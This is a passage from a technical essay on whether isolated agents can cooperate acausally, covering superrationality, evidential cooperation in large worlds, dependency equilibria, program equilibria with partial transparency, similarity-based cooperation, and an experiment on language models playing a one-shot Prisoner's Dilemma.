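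Armstrong later distinguished between playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room and against a copy in the next universe. Only the copies in neighbouring rooms will interact after they have made their decisions. He calls only the different-universe case "fully" acausal trade, and notes that his simple method for breaking acausal trade works in that case but fails in the next-room case. One reply argued that future interactions dominate the next-room case, so it mostly isn't acausal. Another, by Daniel Kokotajlo, held that the underlying phenomenon is exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ.

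Kokotajlo may well be right about the reasoning that leads one copy to cooperate with another. But a copy in the next room also has ordinary reasons to cooperate, since it may have to face the copy it just cheated. An example with both can't show that the reasoning would be enough on its own. A program game is even further from full isolation, because each program reads the other before either acts.

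Full isolation also makes it hard for an agent to learn whether any dependence exists. *ACDT* (Armstrong 2020) describes an agent that reasons causally but also considers causal diagrams with extra arrows from its decision to other events. It adopts whichever diagram best fits its experience. The agent can learn to cooperate with an identical copy once it finds that the two always make the same decision. It can also learn how to act in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds a smaller prize. After trying both choices a few times, the agent will find that it gets the large prize when it takes only the first box and not when it takes both.

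In fully acausal trade, the agent never finds out what its counterpart did, so it can't test for the extra arrow. Armstrong compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the money goes unseen to a charity that may not exist. The agent would have to generalise from predictors it had met to counterparts it would never get any evidence about. Even evidential and functional decision theorists face this difficulty, because they still need a reason to think that dependence exists in a particular case.

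### Prediction in place of reading

Defenders of acausal trade can reply that the delivery of source code matters less than the sceptic claims. Bob's program uses Alice's file only to work out what her program will do, and an accurate prediction would serve the same purpose. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, takes this position. According to the entry, isolated agents cooperate because each knows that the other can predict its behaviour very well and will cooperate or defect accordingly. An agent might plan to cheat by backing out at the last moment, after the other has committed itself, but the entry argues that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict that decision too.

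The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Stapley predicts Clippy's choice with the same accuracy whichever choice Clippy makes, and cooperates exactly when it predicts cooperation. That accuracy is then the match rate in Lewis's condition, so with the standard payoffs Clippy should cooperate if the accuracy is above 2/3. For the two charitable funds, it would have to be above 3/4. Both thresholds are well below the certainty that a proof about the other program provides.

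A predictor can be right most of the time and still give Clippy no reason to cooperate. If 95 per cent of agents like Clippy cooperate, Stapley can predict cooperation in every case and be right 95 per cent of the time. Both p and q are then 1, and Clippy gains by defecting. To give Clippy a reason to cooperate, Stapley has to distinguish an agent that will cooperate from a similar one that won't. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related theorem about players who can change what they do without changing what their opponents observe.

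In the usual thought experiments, the predictor has some access to the person being predicted. *ACDT* also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he expects payment on reaching town. The driver is extremely good at reading facial expressions, so he can tell whether the traveller will pay. The traveller's intentions affect the driver's prediction by showing on the traveller's face. Stapley has no evidence of this kind.

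An isolated agent first needs a reason to think that a suitable counterpart exists. The wiki entry suggests that a superintelligent agent might infer that others exist, since greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. It then lists ways the agents might predict each other. They might know or guess each other's mental architecture, or know that their architectures are similar, so that each one's thinking approximately simulates the other's. They might simulate each other or work out each other's behaviour analytically. It might also be enough for each to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and to work out the best algorithm for pursuing that goal.

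To simulate or analyze a counterpart in another universe, an agent would have to infer the counterpart's architecture from general considerations, such as what kinds of minds evolution or engineering tends to produce. These might be good evidence about how agents of a certain kind usually behave, but they support the same prediction for every agent of that kind, including those that would back out.

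The argument from optimisation needs less information about the other agent. According to the wiki entry, if one agent could do best by defecting, then by symmetry so could the other, and both would get the worse outcome of mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore optimal "under certain assumptions". The important assumption is that the two agents will make the same decision, which rules out the case in which only one defects. Even then, symmetry does not guarantee cooperation, because two causal decision theorists in a symmetrical position both defect.

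Clippy's incentive to cooperate also depends on how well Stapley can predict Clippy, so even complete knowledge of Stapley's goals and abilities would not be enough to justify cooperating. Clippy should cooperate only if it has reason to think that Stapley, in another universe, has evidence that distinguishes a Clippy that will cooperate from one that will defect. Both might know the same general facts about how minds arise, but those facts don't determine whether this particular Clippy will carry out its side of the trade. Stapley could predict Clippy better by examining a detailed example of similar reasoning, and the only reasoning it can examine in that much detail is its own.

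## The view that similarity can replace inspection

Clippy cannot examine Stapley's reasoning, but if the two reason in much the same way, whatever Clippy concludes about cooperating is evidence of what Stapley will conclude, and neither needs the other's code. On this view, program games were never the right model of acausal trade, because isolated agents would rely on the similarity of their reasoning.

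### Superrationality

Hofstadter named this idea superrationality in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose "C" or "D" without consulting anyone. Each friend's choice would count in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

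Hofstadter argued that every rational person must accept a valid argument, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If reasoning settles the question, all twenty players will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are $57 each and $19 each. A rational player prefers $57 and so cooperates. Superrational players reason this way and rely on one another to do the same.

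The argument is the same even if the other players have already answered. Hofstadter imagines their replies in sealed envelopes on the table. Someone who writes 49 as the answer to the division and then corrects it to 39 will now think the other envelopes probably contain 39 too, even though the correction didn't change what is in them.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15, which is less than universal defection would have paid them. At least three of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, one said he would feel better cooperating, and one didn't want an international journal to list him as a defector. Hofstadter wished he had stressed the players' rationality more in his letter. Even so, the result is some evidence against expecting intelligent people to converge on his argument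 unprompted.

One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to it. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and accurately predicted that six or seven would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against that many cooperators would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Buresh used his similarity to the others to estimate how many would cooperate, but he kept that estimate fixed when he compared his own options, in effect setting the dependence d to 0. Hofstadter agreed that people who think their decision is independent of the others' should defect.

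### How much one choice reveals

A player's own choice can be evidence about what similar reasoners choose. Suppose a player considers every share of cooperators among similar reasoners, from none to all, equally likely. If the player treats its own choice as one observation from this population, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that another member cooperates if the player does, and 1/3 if the player defects. The difference, d, is therefore 1/3, which is exactly the threshold for the standard payoffs. If the player has already seen what eighteen other members chose, its own choice changes the estimate much less, and d falls to 1/21, whatever the eighteen chose.

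Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, sums up this effect as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In his version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can either give the other nineteen $2 each or take $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. He then adds a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly and tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. Once players have heard this, they learn almost nothing more about the others from their own choice, so they defect. They would also have reason to defect if they had been told that everyone else would cooperate. Any one player would like this information, but they all do worse when they all receive it. To avoid this, Oesterheld proposes that players commit in advance to cooperating whatever they hear.

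Isolated agents will never see what their counterparts do, so no such observation can weaken the evidence that their own choice gives them about their counterparts' choices. People on Earth usually know a good deal about one another's behaviour, which is one reason Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few applications here and looks for them much further away.

### Cooperation across a large universe

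Treutlein later modelled Oesterheld's proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It starts from the hypothesis that the universe is vast or infinite, or one of many, and so probably contains distant agents who think about dilemmas like this one much as humans do. The number of agents matters because few of them would be close copies of anyone on Earth. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents are uncorrelated with us, and that our cooperating raises the probability that each of the rest cooperates by only one percentage point. If there are a billion correlated agents, we can still expect ten million more of them to cooperate. Treutlein thinks that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite, but his model covers only a finite number of agents.

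The similar agents must also have different values, or they would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can reduce suffering slightly further, which they value at 1, or help create a happy, inventive society that other agents would value at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also contains suffering she could easily relieve. Both would be better off if each served the other's goal.

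This arrangement works only if agents with different goals can still make decisions in similar ways. Oesterheld argues that they can, because a decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, whatever those are. Twenty sadists playing his game for hours of torture instead of money would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. One of the main disputes about ECL is whether a difference in goals would weaken the correlation between agents' decisions.

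An agent must also care about what happens outside its own region. Someone who values only their own experiences, or only events on Earth, gains nothing from a favour in another universe. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give relatively little to charity, which suggests that their concern weakens with distance. Agents must also be able to work out roughly what others value and to provide it.

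Finally, ECL needs a decision theory that accounts for non-causal dependence. Oesterheld doesn't choose between evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and their relatives, since most of them support superrationality. Causal decision theory supports it only in special cases. If a causal decision theorist learned that someone would copy them tonight and make them play against the copies tomorrow, they would commit today to cooperating, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate too. But they would have no such reason to cooperate with agents who already exist in another universe.

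### Dependency equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares its actions while holding the other players' actions fixed, as Buresh did, which rules out superrational reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced an alternative in 2003, which *Dependency equilibria* (2024) describes as an attempt to rationalise cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief that assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions. Each player's actions with positive probability must maximise that player's conditional expected payoff, which is the payoff it expects given that it takes the action.

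If the players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability 0, and calculating what a defector should expect means dividing by zero. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) gives this as the reason for defining the equilibrium through a limit. We consider a sequence of beliefs that approaches the belief we want to test, where every action has positive probability under each belief in the sequence.

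For the standard payoffs, suppose the probability that both players cooperate is 1 − 1/r and the probability that both defect is 1/r, where r = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each player can then be sure that the other makes the same choice, so a player who cooperates gets 2 and one who defects gets 0. Cooperating is therefore better for every r, and the probability that both cooperate approaches 1 as r grows, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

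A different sequence also approaches certain mutual cooperation but makes defection the better choice. If each player independently defects with probability 1/r, a defector expects 3(1 − 1/r), which approaches 3 as r grows, while a cooperator's expected payoff approaches only 2. Certainty of mutual cooperation fixes p at 1 but leaves q open, and cooperating is best only if q is at most 2/3. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so whoever applies it can choose a value of q that makes cooperation work, whereas a real agent would need a reason to believe that value.

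Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. So are the many beliefs in which each player might take either action and d is exactly 1/3 for both, which makes the two actions equally good. A player who considers every share of cooperators equally likely has such a belief: the probability is 1/3 that both cooperate, 1/3 that both defect and 1/6 for each mixed outcome. Either action is then worth 1. There is a similar equilibrium for every overall rate of cooperation between 0 and 1. Games typically have many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the Nash equilibria of a generic game, which are isolated points, with the high-dimensional set used to describe its dependency equilibria.

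### What Treutlein proved

Treutlein extended dependency equilibria to games in which players know only the probabilities of one another's types. The usual solution for such games is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type's action is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and the players' actions are independent given their types. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, each type in this equilibrium does whatever is best for its own goals in its own universe, which in the standard game means defecting.

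Treutlein's folk theorem concerns plans that specify a definite action for each player and type. If every type does at least as well under the plan as in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the plan is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn had proved this for ordinary two-player games. Treutlein proves the theorem by constructing beliefs that give nearly all the probability to the plan and a little to the Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from the plan must conclude that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium too. Since nobody prefers the Nash equilibrium to the plan, nobody has a reason to depart. The argument for mutual cooperation above uses the same construction, with mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium.

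The theorem resembles Tennenholtz's result for program games, where many outcomes can also be stable. But in a program game, if a player deviates from the plan, the other players' programs read the change and respond to it. In Treutlein's construction, nothing responds to the deviation, and the player only comes to believe that the others have deviated too.

Treutlein also proved that if every belief in the sequence treats the players' actions as independent, the resulting dependency equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The condition has to apply to the whole sequence because certainty that both players cooperate technically counts as independence, since the probability that both cooperate and the product of the two separate probabilities are both 1. In the standard game, independence throughout the sequence therefore leaves only mutual defection, even for evidential decision theorists.

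### Where the dependence comes from

These results show that evidential reasoners can cooperate if they believe their actions are suitably correlated, but not if they believe their actions are independent. The results do not establish which belief is right, and Treutlein sets aside what makes decisions dependent and how an agent could tell. He also assumes that all players share one belief about how everyone will act, which he considers too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation could produce such a belief.

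Spohn explained the dependence by earlier causal contact, which gives the players' actions a common cause. Agents in different universes have had no such contact. Treutlein suggests that the dependence between them could be logical, or that the similarity of their algorithms and situations could serve as an abstract common cause. He also doubts that an agent can settle what its choice is evidence of before it starts choosing, because it has to predict what a similar but not identical reasoner would do while that reasoner is trying to predict the agent.

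*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives some of the correlation instead of assuming it. It studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so what they do can change what they believe about others. Its idealised agent considers a universe more probable the shorter its description. Two similar agents can be described more briefly than two dissimilar ones, so the agent starts out favouring universes that contain others like itself. The paper proves that, under this agent's beliefs, its own policy always carries some information about its environment. The agent needs no access to anyone's code, but the amount of information could be small, corresponding to a d far below 1/3.

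One of their examples shows how much cooperation can depend on the players' starting belief. Two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the other follows the same policy as itself and the remaining probability to the two policies being independent. In the first round, d equals α. Cooperating in this game costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so a player cooperates at once only if α is above 1/2. With the standard payoffs, α would have to be above 1/3. If α is somewhat too low, both players defect at first, but each matching move makes the same-policy hypothesis more likely, and d can eventually rise far enough that they start cooperating and never stop. Isolated agents cannot see each other's moves, so their d stays at α.

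### Inspection and similarity compared

A player who inspects FairBot's code learns how FairBot would respond to each program the player might submit, and so learns that d is high. When players rely on similarity instead, learning what the other agent has actually chosen brings d close to 0.

Inspection can also link the actions of programs as different as DupocBot and grounded simulation, whatever their programmers' reasons for writing them. When players rely on similarity, what an action is evidence of depends on the reasons for it. Oesterheld points out that cooperating for superrational reasons is no evidence of what people who reject superrationality will do. Similarly, a player called Dennis can't benefit by adopting the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis", because a similar player called Dana would adopt the corresponding rule with her own name in it, and both would defect.

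A superrational agent doesn't need a partner who can repay it. Oesterheld argues that it should help correlated agents even if they can do nothing for it, because doing so is evidence that others will help it in the same way. It also has no reason to pretend to cooperate, since its counterparts can't see the pretense and are likely to be pretending too if it does. But unlike FairBot, it isn't protected against exploitation. If it overestimates how similar its counterpart is, it can cooperate with a defector, and it will never find out.

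## How much an agent must know about its counterpart's program

FairBot receives its opponent's exact code, whereas an isolated agent receives nothing. Many pairs of agents fall in between. One may have watched the other make a few decisions, or may know only that the same company built them both. If programs could cooperate on very little information, the gap between program games and acausal trade might look small. Several formal models now allow some estimates of how little is enough. In all of them, however, the information has to change when the other agent's program changes, and a small amount of such information is more useful than a detailed description that would stay the same whatever the program was.

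### Programs that act on beliefs

In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, two players choose programs from a finite list. The list is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program on the list, instead of the opponent's code. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program its opponent might submit. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's game. If the map is constant, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

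DupocBot's original code deals with one known opponent, so it needs adapting. For each program that has positive probability under the belief, the adapted version searches for a proof that the program would cooperate with it if that program knew exactly whom it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 called the caution parameter. Duclaux and colleagues adapt other programs in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the opponents with which the original program would cooperate.

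Suppose the adapted DupocBot assigns 60 per cent probability to its opponent being DupocBot, 25 per cent to CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and 15 per cent to DefectBot. It finds proofs that DupocBot and CooperateBot cooperate, and their probabilities add up to 0.85. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. If the opponent is DefectBot, the less cautious version gets −1. The original DupocBot could never get this payoff, because it cooperated only after proving that its actual opponent would cooperate, whereas the adapted version proves this only about programs that its opponent might be.

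The threshold rule also makes the dependence d either 0 or 1. A player who switches from a cooperating program to a defecting one changes the belief that the other program receives. If the total falls from above α to below it, the other program switches from cooperation to defection and d is 1. If the total stays on the same side of α, d is 0, however much the belief changes.

### Undetectable deviations

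A player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, the list must contain another program that plays that action when it receives that belief and gives the opponent the same belief as the original program does.

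Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that each player submits one definite program instead of choosing among several at random.) Here is the proof for two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's programs are in equilibrium, and that when they meet, Alice's plays action a and Bob's plays action b.
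2. Suppose also that Alice would do better against b with some other action, a*.
3. Since Alice has undetectable deviations, the list contains a program that gives Bob's program the same belief as before and that plays a* on the belief Alice's program receives about Bob.
4. Let Alice switch to this program. Bob's program is still the one he submitted, so the belief about Bob is unchanged and Alice's new program plays a*.
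5. Bob's program receives the same belief about Alice as before, so it still plays b.
6. Alice is now better off, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium. This contradicts step 1, so a must already have been Alice's best reply to b.
7. The same argument applies to Bob. Each action is therefore a best reply to the other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

For the converse, given any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays that player's equilibrium action. Neither player can change the other's action by switching programs, so neither can gain.

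In the standard dilemma, mutual defection is therefore the only outcome left. This holds even if only Alice has undetectable deviations. The first six steps show that she defects in any pure equilibrium. Bob can always get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so he won't submit a program that cooperates with her and gets −1.

The condition can hold even when Bob's program learns a great deal about Alice's. Suppose Bob's program sees how Alice's behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, none of which will occur in the real game. Alice can still submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the game. The signal can reveal only a limited amount if both players are to remain free to deviate in this way, because every group of indistinguishable programs must include at least one that cooperates and one that defects on any given belief. With eight programs on the list, the opponent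 can therefore receive at most four different beliefs.

A small chance of detection can be enough to deter defection. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) describes two firms that each believe their action may leak to the other. A firm that defects risks discovery and harsh punishment, so both firms may cooperate. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the same idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Someone who decides to defect may think the other player will sense their guilt.

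If the only punishment is that the other player defects too, then with the standard payoffs d is the probability of a leak, which must be above 1/3. If a punished defector ends up with −10 instead of 0, a leak probability above 1/13 is enough. But agents in different universes cannot detect each other's defections or punish them.

### Agents who observe nothing

Clippy and Stapley correspond to a constant transparency map. Each has only a prior, the belief that an agent holds before it gets any evidence about a particular counterpart. Clippy's prior might come from a careful theory of how minds evolve, and might contain more information about Stapley than a weak signal would. But a signal depends on what the opponent actually submitted, whereas Clippy's prior would be the same if Stapley defected, so it gives Stapley no reason to cooperate. (A prior over many possible counterparts raises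 further problems of its own.)

The theorem does not settle whether Clippy should cooperate. Like any result about Nash equilibria, it covers a change by one player while the other's program stays fixed, and step 4 of the proof relies on this. A superrational player would object to that step, because if Alice and Bob reason alike, Alice's decision to switch is evidence that Bob has switched too, even though neither could detect the other's change. So the theorem leaves open arguments for cooperation based on similarity, but it does refute the suggestion that two isolated agents could cooperate as FairBot does just by replacing the missing code with a good enough general theory of each other.

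### How much transparency eight programs needed

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation required in a small example with the standard payoffs. Their main list contains these eight programs:

| Program | What it does when it knows its opponent |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result |
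| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
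| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

When each program has exact information about its opponent, some equilibria always produce cooperation and others always produce defection. In another, the players randomise and both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Players can also include CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in the mix, but these are too easy to exploit on their own. For example, OBot defects against TitForTatBot, which still cooperates.

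Duclaux and colleagues then made each program uncertain about its opponent. Its belief covers every program on the list but gives more weight to those close to the actual opponent. They tried two measures of closeness. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's source code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one.

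Their table of outcomes gives one such belief if each additional difference in behaviour divides a program's weight by three. If the opponent submits DupocBot, the belief assigns about 72 per cent to DupocBot, 8 per cent each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, 3 per cent to DefectBot, and between 1 and 2 per cent to the other three programs together. The adapted DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to just over 80 per cent. Two adapted DupocBots with a caution of 0.8 therefore cooperate with each other. If one player switches to DefectBot, the total drops to 3 per cent and the other program defects.

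To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level between 0 and 1. Before any signal arrives, the opponent is equally likely to be any of the eight programs, so identifying it takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers. The transparency level is the average fraction of those bits that the signal supplies. It is about 0.59 in the example just given.

They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at several levels of caution, and calculated all the equilibria at each point. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

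| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.5, cooperation requires little information about the other program. A behavioural signal at 0.14 leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs, and a syntactic signal at 0.07 leaves as much as a choice among nearly seven. With a caution of 0.8, a behavioural signal has to reduce the uncertainty to the equivalent of about three. If the programs require certainty, they need full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on opponents with which they would not cooperate.

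Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. To find out which equilibrium would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency. In those ranges, they cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

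The low thresholds are less encouraging for isolated agents than they look. The transparency level measures how much one could learn from a single program drawn at random from the belief, but the adapted programs receive the entire belief, and the map always produces the same belief for a given opponent. Even at a transparency of 0.07, a player who switches programs always changes the other program's input. The change may be small, but if it carries the total across the caution level, d goes from 0 to 1. A faint signal can therefore reliably reveal defection because it has no noise. A signal that varied randomly would presumably need to be stronger.

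The figures also apply to this particular list. Duclaux and colleagues tested longer and shorter lists only at full transparency, where 97.5 to 100 per cent of populations still reached cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. The thresholds above assume that DupocBot fails to find the proof it searches for. If it succeeds, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in ranges of low transparency separated by gaps.

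A more basic difficulty is that isolated agents have no agreed list of possible opponents. The adapted programs can add up probabilities only because both players know the full list, and because proof or simulation can establish in advance how each program on it behaves towards the others. Clippy would have to come up with its own list, which might not include Stapley.

### A single number for difference

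Programs may not need a belief about which program they are facing. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives only one number, measuring how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their programs came from the same code base.

Their simplest example uses the standard payoffs plus 1. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which each program draws independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

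If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the noise can never take the observed difference above 1, and both programs always cooperate. Now suppose that Alice lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally. This raises the gap to 0.1. Bob's program still cooperates if the difference is at most 1, so it now defects when the noise is above 0.9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Alice's program cooperates only if the difference is at most 0.9, so it defects when the noise is above 0.8, which happens 20 per cent of the time. With the standard payoffs, Alice saves 0.2 by defecting and loses 0.3 from Bob's defections, which leaves her with 1.9 instead of 2.

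Small changes of threshold always have this two-to-one effect, so d is 1/2 for these programs, which is above the 1/3 that the standard payoffs require. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that such thresholds form an equilibrium when the benefit of cooperation to the other player is at least twice its cost. This condition is needed because a d of 1/2 is not enough at lower ratios.

The shape of the noise matters more than its amount. If the noise is ten times larger, the players can choose thresholds ten times higher and get the same results. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, full cooperation is impossible, because the only program certain to cooperate is one that cooperates at every observed difference, and the other player could exploit it. Partial cooperation is still possible. For example, with normally distributed noise and a benefit of twice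 the cost, threshold programs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

Faking similarity has a more direct effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider players who can try to make the number 0 and succeed with a fixed probability. If a player who always defects succeeds with probability f, the other program still cooperates with probability f, and d for the choice between full cooperation and constant defection is 1 − f. With the standard payoffs, the other program no longer deters constant defection once f is above 2/3.

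They also prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. For any outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves, some measure of the difference between their programs makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single bit can be enough. In the proof, the measure is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, and if one player deviates, the other's program responds as harshly as it can.

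Each program therefore needs to receive very little information, but whoever calculates the number may need to know both programs exactly. In this respect the construction is like CliqueBot, except that something outside the two programs compares them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that if nobody compares the programs and the number is a constant, as it would be for isolated agents, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain.

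Similarity-based cooperation has an advantage over program games in which players can read each other's programs in full. Those games have a great many equilibria, and players might fail to settle on the same one. With similarity-based cooperation, if the game is symmetric with separate contributions from each player, a natural measure of difference allows only one best pair of payoffs, which gives both players equal shares. But players can still settle on a worse equilibrium. In the threshold example, any common threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is constant defection.

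Finding the cooperative equilibrium by trial and error is also difficult. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, improving each network in turn against the other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Making cooperation depend on similarity benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same, so neither network would gain by doing it first. In another 28 runs, both networks first learned to cooperate with exact copies and to defect against random opponents. Of these pairs, 26 then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, although they lost some of their initial cooperation. Isolated agents could prepare in the same way, but they could not then train against each other.

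### Similarity scores and language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, and never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

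The same score can justify either cooperation or defection, depending on how the reader interprets it. Some models took a score of s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume what the other player would do in the remaining cases, and they usually assumed defection. Then p is s, q is 0 and d is s, so the standard payoffs favour cooperation above 33 per cent. In a few cases, a model assumed that a player who didn't match it would do the opposite. Then p is s, q is 1 − s and d is 2s − 1, so cooperation is worthwhile only above 67 per cent.

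Kundu and colleagues turn the more common reading into an equilibrium concept. Both players start with the same strategy, and each supposes that if it departs from that strategy, the other will depart in the same way with probability b and otherwise keep to it. With the standard payoffs, a player who departs from mutual cooperation expects 3(1 − b), which is no better than 2 if b is at least 1/3. A player who departs from mutual defection expects 3b − 1, which is better than 0 if b is above 1/3. Here b has the role of d, and above the threshold mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But this model, like Treutlein's, takes the players' belief about their connection as given.

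In the experiments, that belief often had little to do with any real connection. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When models judged their similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated it high. A player whose opponent cooperates because of a random score has no incentive to cooperate in return, since defecting would not have changed the score. Isolated agents that cooperate because they feel they must be alike may likewise give their counterparts no incentive to cooperate.

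### Simulating a counterpart with errors

The equilibrium for grounded simulation also depends on exact information, because each program runs its opponent's actual code. An agent that had to reconstruct its counterpart's code from partial information would sometimes get the wrong result. The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Suppose that e, the probability of cooperating outright, is 0.05 and that each time a program runs its opponent, there is a 5 per cent chance that it gets the opposite of the true result. Let x be the probability that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. It cooperates outright with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs the copy, and sees cooperation either because the copy cooperated and there was no error or because the copy defected and there was one:

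x = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.95x + 0.05(1 − x))

The solution is x = 0.0975/0.145, or about 0.67. Without errors the two programs would always cooperate. A 5 per cent error rate reduces their cooperation by a third, because a mistaken defection deep in the chain of simulations is copied up the chain unless another error cancels it. Two players using tit for tat in a repeated game would echo a mistaken defection in the same way. Longer chains make the problem worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version with e = 0.01, which is harmless if every simulation is exact, but with 5 per cent errors two such programs would cooperate only about 55 per cent of the time.

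The errors also destroy the equilibrium. With e back at 0.05, a program earns 2x, or about 1.34, against a copy of itself. If a player submits CooperateBot instead, the other program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525, and the player earns 3 × 0.9525 − 1, or about 1.86. DefectBot would earn only about 0.29. The best reply to the program is to cooperate unconditionally, because any program that copies will also copy mistakes. But if Alice submits CooperateBot, Bob no longer has a reason to reward cooperation and can earn 3 by submitting DefectBot.

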